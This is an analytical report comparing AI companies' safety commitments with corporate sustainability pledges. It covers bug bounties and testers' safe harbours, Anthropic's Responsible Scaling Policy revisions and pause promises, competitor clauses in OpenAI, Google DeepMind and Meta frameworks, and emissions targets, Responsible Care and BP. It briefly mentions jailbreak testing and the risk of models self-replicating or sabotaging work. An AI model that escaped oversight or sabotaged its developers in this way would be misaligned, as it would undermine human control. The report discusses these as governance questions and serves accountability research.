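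A score of zero is more worrying for bug bounties than for model weights, because secrecy doesn't help a bounty, which attracts more reports if people know about it. Wang and colleagues found the low scores surprising for this reason. They could still have missed a programme open only to invited testers. Their evidence also ends in December 2024, before the biology bounties and Google's separate AI programme, so the scores are probably too low for 2026.

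The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index includes "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities" as one of six indicators of risk assessment. The reviewers grade the six together, so no company gets a grade for its bounty alone. A company could cut its bounty and keep its grade by improving its own tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

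### Protection for testers, and reports that reach everyone

People who test a model for dangerous behaviour often have to do things that its terms of service forbid. The company may close their accounts or, in the worst case, sue them. Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied company policies in 2024 and found them unclear and uneven. According to Wang and colleagues, Longpre's team argued that these policies suppress outside reporting because researchers fear legal reprisal.

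Longpre's group proposed a *safe harbour* with a legal and a technical part. Under the legal part, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical part, it promises not to suspend their accounts for this work, since a ban can also end a study.

In 2025 the group also proposed that testers describe flaws on a standard form, that companies accept reports of a broad range of flaws, and that a shared centre pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect. The centre would help because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and testers now have to find the right contact at each one.

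Companies have adopted more of this for security flaws than for model behaviour. Anthropic's bounty has a legal safe harbour, but Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith, and the rules don't mention account suspensions. The rules also exclude jailbreaks from the bounty, so it isn't clear that the safe harbour protects someone who tests for them. Anthropic's older rules asked researchers to report separately to each affected company, which the proposed centre would make unnecessary. Other companies can learn from OpenAI's public flaw records, but only about security.

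### Too many reports

A language model can write a convincing bug report in seconds, whether or not there is a bug. In March 2026 Google complained of a surge in AI-written reports to its bounty for open-source software and began to demand stronger proof. Some of the reports described bugs that didn't exist. The Google statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) only raises the standard of proof, though the article presents it as a ban on AI-generated reports.

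The stronger proof evidently wasn't enough. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through that bounty, according to Markovic (2026), *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. The programme stays open, and it also covers repository settings and the supply chain (the outside components that go into the software).

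This is the clearest narrowing among the bounties described here, but it has little to do with Google's AI pledge. The programme covers software such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular, and the pause didn't close Google's separate bounty for AI products.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused payouts in the spring because AI was helping people find flaws faster than projects could repair them, according to HackerOne's statement in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. One affected project, Node.js, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them. A stricter standard of proof would help with Google's invalid reports, but not with a project that has more genuine flaws than its volunteers can fix.

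A company can lower its rewards without caring less about reports. Google cut some Chrome rewards in 2026 and asked for short reports with a working demonstration, as Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* describes. Google still expected its total payouts to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. AI had made some flaws easier to find, so it is reasonable to pay less for each.

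### When closing a programme is reasonable

Suppose Brightwater receives 400 reports a week, of which 30 are real, and an engineer needs two hours to check each one. That is 800 hours of work, enough for 20 full-time engineers. Brightwater then requires every report to include a working proof. If 320 reports lack one and an engineer can reject each in three minutes, the total falls to 176 hours, or between four and five engineers.

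A large company can probably afford that and should try it before closing anything, but a company with one engineer can't, and its reports of real flaws will wait in a growing backlog. A pause may be sensible there, because an open programme that nobody keeps up with misleads researchers into thinking someone is dealing with their reports. But the 30 real flaws remain during the pause, and attackers can use AI to look for them too.

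Google handled its pause fairly well by these standards. It first tried requiring stricter proof, then announced the change, kept processing the reports it already had, and directed researchers to its other programmes. But it gave no figures that would let outsiders check how bad the flood of reports was. Google can also afford more reviewers than almost anyone, so the pause was partly a choice about where to put staff. Money does less to add volunteer maintainers, who also review these reports, because a company can't simply hire more of them.

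A month later, OpenAI instead raised its security rewards. Its engineers use the company's own models to reproduce flaws and test repairs, which may make it easier to handle a large number of reports. Invite-only programmes avoid many of these reports by limiting who can submit. Anthropic said it kept its 2025 jailbreak bounty closed to the public so that it could give timely feedback, though a closed programme also turns away uninvited people who happen to find a serious flaw.

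Google has promised an update on its open-source bounty in the first quarter of 2027, but hasn't promised to reopen the part it paused. The bounty's reward table has listed no amounts for product vulnerabilities since October, so outsiders can see whether the payments resume.

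## Promises to pause that were made conditional

A promise to stop training is a harder test of what a large AI company will give up for safety than a bug bounty, which costs it little. Keeping the promise can set the company back months and perhaps lose it its lead. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, added an exception about rivals in 2024, and replaced the general promise with much narrower ones in February 2026.

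### The promise of 2023

The first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Each level had its own safeguards for storing and using models.

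Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety rules for them. The procedure was fairly precise:

1. Anthropic tests a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, and every three months.
2. The tests give an early warning, when the model is still about a sixfold increase away from the real danger. Since four is less than six, the model shouldn't cross the line between two tests.
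3. If a test gives a warning and the next level's safeguards are ready, training continues with those safeguards on.
4. If they aren't ready, training stops while Anthropic checks for a false alarm. If the danger is real, training resumes only once the safeguards are in place.
5. If the model has already crossed the line, Anthropic locks down the weights and considers deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

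Anthropic allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as possible. A competitor with a popular product and weak safeguards would not have come close to qualifying.

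### The footnote of October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 15 October 2024 and kept the commitment to pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. The rules on pausing no longer mentioned finances, and committed Anthropic only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

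The most important change was in footnote 18. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. A year earlier, in 2023, the exception had required an imminent global catastrophe, and the footnote had ruled out a competitor's carelessness as an excuse.

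The change log at the end of version 2.0 lists eleven notable changes but not this exception. According to the log, the update maintains Anthropic's "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, still opened by calling the policy a "public commitment" of this kind. Someone who read only the summary and the log would have thought the pledge was unconditional.

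In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the London nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund conclude that the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They add that many people thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The pledge therefore became conditional in October 2024, about sixteen months before most of the public argument about it.

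Anthropic made two smaller changes shortly before it first used ASL-3 protections, for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. On 31 March it dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, calling the promise an unnecessary complication. On 14 May it removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

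The log records both changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic justified the second by arguing that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may well be right, but a standard is easier to trust when a company sets it long before having to meet it.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. The three main versions compare like this:

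| Question | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards aren't ready? | Anthropic pauses training or delays release. | It uses equally strong interim measures, or else withdraws the model and pauses training. | It must delay only "highly capable" models, and only in two situations that depend on competitors. |
| When can rivals' conduct loosen the rules? | In an extreme emergency | When a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Rivals' conduct decides from the start whether a duty to delay applies. |
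| How does Anthropic prepare for a pause? | It manages its plans and finances to support one. | It sets expectations inside the company and runs exercises. | No specific duty |
| What does it publish about risk? | Test results, where possible | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Some of Anthropic's duties still apply whatever competitors do. It must keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include software that screens conversations and bug bounties for jailbreaks. The company also keeps an officer responsible for the policy and an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and about once a year an outside party checks that it has followed its own procedures. Williams and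 Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards it already had in place.

The stricter demands for more dangerous models became "industry-wide recommendations". One is that a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Another is security at roughly Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level that Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

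Two commitments to delay remain in an appendix. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
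- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it must delay until it matches them.

Neither duty applies if a careless competitor is close behind, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. They also don't apply if Anthropic can't tell whether there is such a competitor, and Anthropic warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information. The pledge therefore binds Anthropic when waiting would put it at the least disadvantage, because it is either far ahead or among equally careful rivals.

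In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company already has that freedom, and the addition doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

Later versions also changed some thresholds. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon covered models that could significantly help a team backed by experts cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since July, version 3.4 has instead covered models that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists in work on weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model must now be more useful to cross the threshold, but the weapon needn't be as destructive, so it isn't obvious whether the rule became weaker or stronger overall.

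### Do the new documents replace the pause?

A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public, and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. It must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The policy requires outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant parts from the public version.

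The Roadmap lists dated goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments". It hopes publishing them will help safety work compete with more immediate commercial priorities inside the company.

Anthropic's Risk Reports give outsiders more information about the danger, but they don't stop a release. Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is unacceptably high and launch the model anyway. Williams and Freund expect this to cause much less reaction than breaking a promise to pause. However, they know of no other leading developer that explains such decisions in a structured way, and a model can be dangerous inside a company before the public sees it. The reports probably replace the pause as a warning to the world, but not as protection.

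In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make good arguments, but he objects that "They decide what is a good argument." This is slightly too harsh, since the promise to keep ASL-3 protections does limit what Anthropic can release. He is mostly right about models more dangerous than those ASL-3 covers.

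### Anthropic's argument and the replies to it

Anthropic gives part of its case in the policy itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a longer version in a blog post that Williams and Freund summarise. The argument has three premises:

1. The level of catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do.
2. If one careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones take the lead and set the pace.
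3. If crossing a threshold triggers very costly duties, a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed it.

Anthropic concludes that it should promise only what it can do alone, recommend the rest to everyone, and be open about the risks that remain.

The first premise is true, but one company's safeguards can still make a difference. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain why a company can add to the danger even when a rival's model is already less safe. A terrorist may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may find it awkward to switch. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone. The risk of accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, grows with the number of people who use unsafe models.

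The risk of losing control of a model also adds up across companies. If six companies each have a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance is almost 6%, but each company could truthfully say that it had added only about one percentage point. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

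The second premise is more plausible, but nobody has tested it, because Anthropic writes that the situation "has not yet arisen". Giving up a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it in a crisis, but it also means nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had paused. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have pushed governments to solve the problem Anthropic describes. They also argue that a company that believes this problem is real should campaign harder for strong regulation. Karnofsky answers that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

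A lone pause does more damage the longer it lasts. A company that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be in front. The argument against pausing alone is therefore a better reason to limit how long a company waits than to drop the general duty to wait. The argument also depends on the pausing company being more careful than those that overtake it, which every developer can believe about itself.

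Anthropic's version log contains some evidence for the third premise. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it wrote that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue their own goals. Version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that dramatically speed up AI research.

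This fits both Karnofsky's account of a bad incentive and a simpler story in which a company removed a threshold just as its models were about to reach it. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the threshold didn't apply. It had also switched on ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 before it was sure the model needed them, so burdensome duties didn't always stop it from acting early.

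Another remedy for the bad incentive would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 3.0, Anthropic still decides this itself. Calling a model "highly capable" can still trigger an outside review and a duty to delay, so some of that incentive remains.

Williams and Freund's first reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative", mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but they became more positive after studying it. They think Anthropic could otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the footnote to escape when the time came. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly and added other measures. They admit that they were less worried than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

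Williams and Freund's preference is reasonable if those were the only options. But they also suggest firm promises that Anthropic could easily have made, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval for every release above a certain capability level. It isn't clear why the collective-action problem would prevent a company from promising either. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

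### OpenAI's adjustment clause and its relatives

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no exception for competitors. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI added one in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, and then meet four conditions:

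- The adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.
- OpenAI shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which Anthropic could use as soon as a rival was about to pass a threshold, and which didn't require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than the rival. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment is particularly useful to outsiders because it gives them something definite to look for.

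The conditions will be hard to meet honestly, because OpenAI would have to know how capable the rival's model is, how well its safeguards work, and how the total risk would change. Companies struggle to judge how capable even their own models are, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. They also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival may look less careful than it is.

Google DeepMind added a broader clause to its framework in February 2025, saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September. The newer text still allows the company to adjust its security levels if, for example, a model is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. That passage includes no promise to announce the adjustment.

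Meta's threshold includes a comparison with other models. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta builds a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a rival has already released one that is just as useful. Under a literal reading, Meta's model isn't critical, because the attacker could use the rival's. Meta wouldn't have to invoke an exception or tell anyone that it had lowered a standard. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

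Researchers found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compare a company's models with what is already available. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to tools already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and "existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

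### How three careful clauses can produce a low standard

Suppose Brightwater has two competitors, Kestrel and Harrow. Each company receives 1,000 requests a month for help with a weapon, from people who give up if that company refuses. Brightwater and Kestrel both have a clause like OpenAI's. The table shows how many requests each company blocks.

| Event | Brightwater | Kestrel | Harrow | Dangerous answers in total |
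|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 990 | 970 | 950 | 90 |
| Harrow rushes a launch with a weaker filter. | 990 | 970 | 900 | 140 |
| Kestrel lowers its standard but stays above Harrow. | 990 | 910 | 900 | 200 |
| Brightwater does the same and stays above both. | 920 | 910 | 900 | 270 |

The number of dangerous answers has tripled. Harrow caused 50 of the 180 extra answers, and Kestrel and Brightwater, which stayed above it, caused the other 130. Both may sincerely believe they added little, because they think dangerous users would have gone to Harrow anyway. In this example the users don't switch, so both companies are wrong and have broken the condition about overall risk without noticing.

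The standard can also keep falling without any further rush or bad faith. If Kestrel wrongly believes that Harrow blocks only 850 requests and lowers its own filter to 860, Kestrel's filter becomes the weakest of the three. If Harrow has a similar clause, it can then cite Kestrel's filter to justify lowering its own from 900 to 870.

Williams and colleagues describe a fast and a slow form of this problem. In a "race to the bottom", when one company defects, the others quickly lower their safeguards. In the "boiling frog" form, many small reductions add up before anyone notices. A fixed minimum that applies whatever competitors do would limit both. Anthropic's promise to keep ASL-3 protections is such a minimum, though it covers only some of the dangers in the company's policy.

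### The new promises against the calendar

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, along with version 3.0, so a second was due by late August. In October, Anthropic referred to findings published in "Risk Reports". The plural suggests that it had published at least one more by then, but that report may still have been late. An assessor should use the date of each full report to check that no gap is longer than six months. A discussion of a single new model in a system card, the company's name for a model card, doesn't count as a full report.

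The Roadmap is easier to check, because Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording and dates. These are the goals that had reached their deadline or left the Roadmap by 19 October:

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March |
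| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Finish the first phase of a project on extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", according to Anthropic |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Complete by the target date |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
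| Find jailbreaks better than bug bounty hunters can | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 |

This is a fairly good record, although the two April goals were modest. Anthropic only had to begin some projects and write a report, and it had said it was highly confident of meeting both goals. The jailbreak goal was harder. Anthropic compared an automated system with its human bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic set this test and judged the result itself, and has promised to publish more detail.

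Anthropic postponed the first phase of the extreme-security project by four and a half months to use the staff for broader security improvements, which was a sensible reason. It announced the new date ten days before the old one. A copy of the Roadmap that Anthropic published in May mistakenly shows a target of 15 September. The log on the same page already gave 30 September, and Anthropic corrected the error in July, so the discrepancy is not evidence of another postponement.

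Claude's constitution is a public document describing the character and principles Anthropic wants its model to have. Anthropic planned to check a sample of its training data against the constitution and to test its own methods thoroughly. It checked the data but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had tested its methods less extensively than it intended.

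Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline and said it needed time to think about better ones. Stopping the check was reasonable if it was useless, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it was. The Roadmap that Anthropic published in October has no dated goal for alignment, one of the four areas the policy says a Roadmap will cover.

Anthropic retained a promise to update the public constitution within 90 days, but in July it changed the start of that period from the internal revision to the first use of a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification. If it revised the constitution internally on 1 January and first used such a model on 1 June, the public version would be due around 1 April under the old wording and at the end of August under the new wording.

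### Pauses in 2026

The pause that OpenAI described in 2026 applied to internal use of a model rather than to training, so it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if its framework called for stopping a training run.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting the main training of its next model. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no particular incident was behind the decision. The company will continue smaller experiments in the meantime.

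In the same announcement, Anthropic said it won't release new frontier models for general use until it has better filters against misuse. It will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

The pause in releases closely resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to hold a model back until its safeguards were ready. This time Anthropic presented the pause as its own choice, so it is evidence that a company can still pause after dropping a general promise to do so. It also weakens the second premise of Anthropic's argument a little, because Anthropic judged that it could stop for six weeks only nine months after explaining why it couldn't promise to pause alone.

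*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic might gain by making its systems more secure before training begins, which was the delay's stated purpose. To judge that gain, outsiders would need to know which improvements Anthropic had finished by January, and whether it would have waited longer if they weren't ready.

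## What happened to corporate sustainability pledges

Nobody can yet say how often AI companies keep their pledges, because the pledges are few and most have no deadline. Corporate pledges to cut emissions, reduce pollution and stop buying eggs from caged hens go back much further. Many included a numerical target and a deadline, so researchers can count how many companies met them. This gives a *base rate*, the share of comparable cases in which an outcome occurs. The rates range from about 60% for one large group of emissions targets to about 90% for pledges about eggs.

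### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. In that year these companies directly emitted about 2.5 billion tonnes, or 5% of the world's total. The data came from CDP, an organisation that asks companies every year about their emissions, targets and progress.

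The researchers kept only targets that ran for more than three years. Each also had to cover at least 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations, or of those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%. The companies fell into three groups:

| Outcome | Companies | Share | What put a company in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | It reported meeting a target and didn't report missing one. |
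| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | It was still reporting on a target at the end and hadn't met it. |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | It had stopped reporting on its target before the end, without having met it. |

The number of companies counted as having achieved their targets is probably a little too high, because a company with two targets counts if it met one and stopped mentioning the other. Companies also reported their own progress, though the researchers checked that those reporting failure had cut their emissions by less than those reporting success. The researchers left out companies that stopped answering CDP, assuming that most had gone through something like a merger.

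### Why the targets that disappeared matter most

Companies reported 633 successes and 88 failures, a failure rate of 12%, but these figures leave out the targets that disappeared. Jiang and colleagues compared the disappeared targets that limited total emissions with the companies' actual 2020 emissions and found that 63.2% of these companies would have missed their target. If the same share applies to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 200 more companies failed, and the true failure rate is about 28%.

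The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020. Companies whose targets disappeared had also been more likely to fall behind schedule in earlier years. The energy sector is the clearest example of how disappearances can make a record look better. Eleven of its 28 companies had stopped reporting on their targets, and only two others reported a failure. By reported failures alone, the sector looks better than companies that make materials such as steel and cement.

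However, more than a third of the disappeared targets would have been met, and some companies had replaced theirs with stricter ones. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. In 2020, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention its target for that year. The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. These may well be more ambitious, but anyone checking in 2020 whether Finnair kept its promises had to wait until 2025.

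Targets disappeared more often in countries that require companies to disclose environmental data, and in countries that put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target quietly than to miss it in public. They also suggest another explanation for the difference: companies elsewhere may be reporting successes that wouldn't hold up if checked.

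### Credit for the promise, silence about the result

The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of the reports acknowledged the miss. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. The press covered three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had admitted missing their targets.

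The researchers found no coverage of disappeared targets, but their method may have missed some. They searched headlines for words such as "fail", "miss" and "behind", so a headline with "dropped" or "scrapped" instead would not have matched. They also excluded headlines that mentioned a future year such as 2030, so they could have missed a story about a company swapping one target for another. Still, a better search probably wouldn't have found stories about most of the 320.

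Investors didn't react much either. The researchers found no significant change in share prices around the days when a failure was reported, and no increase in environmental proposals from shareholders. The environmental ratings that investors buy from specialist firms didn't fall, except at one rating firm for companies that had missed an easy target. Companies had gained better ratings and friendlier press coverage when they announced the targets, and they mostly kept that credit after missing them.

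After articles about their missed targets, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected over roughly two weeks, and FedEx's did about 4.2% worse. Two cases prove little, since many things move a share price in two weeks. But if the articles were the cause, investors punished two companies that had been honest about missing their targets and ignored hundreds that had said nothing.

### Responsible Care, a programme that members joined and kept

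A company can also do everything a pledge asks without much changing. In the 1980s, public opinion of the American chemical industry collapsed, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

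The practices specified what companies had to set up but not what results they had to achieve. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste, but each decided by how much, and a scheme to save office paper could have counted. Members graded their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

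In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members had cleaned up faster than chemical companies outside the association. They used a government register of toxic releases that covered 1987 to 1996, so it included the years before the programme. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They worked in four steps:

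1. They weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they are. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they worked out how much a plant of a given size would normally release.
3. They scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level, and combined the scores of each company's plants.
4. They compared how the scores of members and non-members changed from year to year.

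Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. After 1990, non-members sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points, and members by less than two. A stricter test, based on how each company changed after joining or leaving, found no significant difference between members and others. Few companies joined or left, so this result was based on little data. King and Lenox are therefore fairly confident that the programme didn't help, but much less sure that it did harm.

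The study is especially useful because it compares members with non-members. Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half in this period, so a typical member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction and credited Responsible Care. Without data on non-members, nobody could have shown that the credit was wrong. One weakness is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

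### What later studies changed

The programme looked even worse in later estimates that adjusted for the kind of company that chooses to join. In those estimates, members' plants produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001.

The results for accidents are much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that joining Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. A second method put the number prevented at only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, though both methods found a reduction. One plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its staff, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

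The association did respond to criticism. It answered King and Lenox's findings by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, members also needed certification from an outside auditor. In Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

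That credit may have been premature. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste plan without making the plan stricter.

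Another possible reason is that the law had come to require much of what Responsible Care did. Quality Digest reports that 87% of the program went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. By then, non-members had to do many of the same things as members, so a certificate could add less.

### BP's targets from 2020 to 2025

On 4 August 2020 the oil company BP announced that it would cut its oil and gas production by at least a million barrels a day by 2030, or 40% from the 2019 level (*Form 6-K*, 2020, filed with the American securities regulator). By the same year, BP also aimed to cut emissions from its own operations by 30–35% and emissions from the oil and gas it extracts, most of which customers burn, by 35–40%.

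BP's pledge was worded more softly than the headlines suggested. BP "expected" production to fall, and used the word "commitment" for the cash it would return to shareholders. It also planned to reach the lower figure through "active portfolio management", which includes selling oil fields. Selling a field reduces BP's production but not world production if the buyer keeps pumping.

These are the main revisions:

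| Date | Oil and gas production in 2030, compared with 2019 | Emissions from operations in 2030, compared with 2019 | Reason BP gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2020 | 40% lower | 30–35% lower | Energy markets were shifting towards low carbon. |
| 8 February 2022 | 40% lower | 50% lower | The new strategy was working. |
| 7 February 2023 | 25% lower | 50% lower | The world also needed secure and affordable energy. |
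| 26 February 2025 | About 4–12% lower | 45–50% lower | BP had gone "too far, too fast" and wanted to create more value for shareholders. |

BP's first revision strengthened its pledge. S&P Global's *BP raises energy transition targets* (2022) reports that BP also promised net-zero emissions by 2050 from the products it sells. In the spring of 2022, BP would have appeared to be going further than it had promised.

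A year later, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, BP (2023) raised its planned production for 2030 from about 1.5 million barrels a day to about 2 million. It also lowered its aim for emissions from its oil and gas to a cut of 20–30%. BP disclosed the old and new figures under the heading "Leaning further into bp's strategy". A few lines later, it noted that its reported production in 2022 was already around 40% lower than in 2019. This was because it had stopped counting its share of the Russian company Rosneft, which the original 40% target had never included. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that BP had met its target eight years early.

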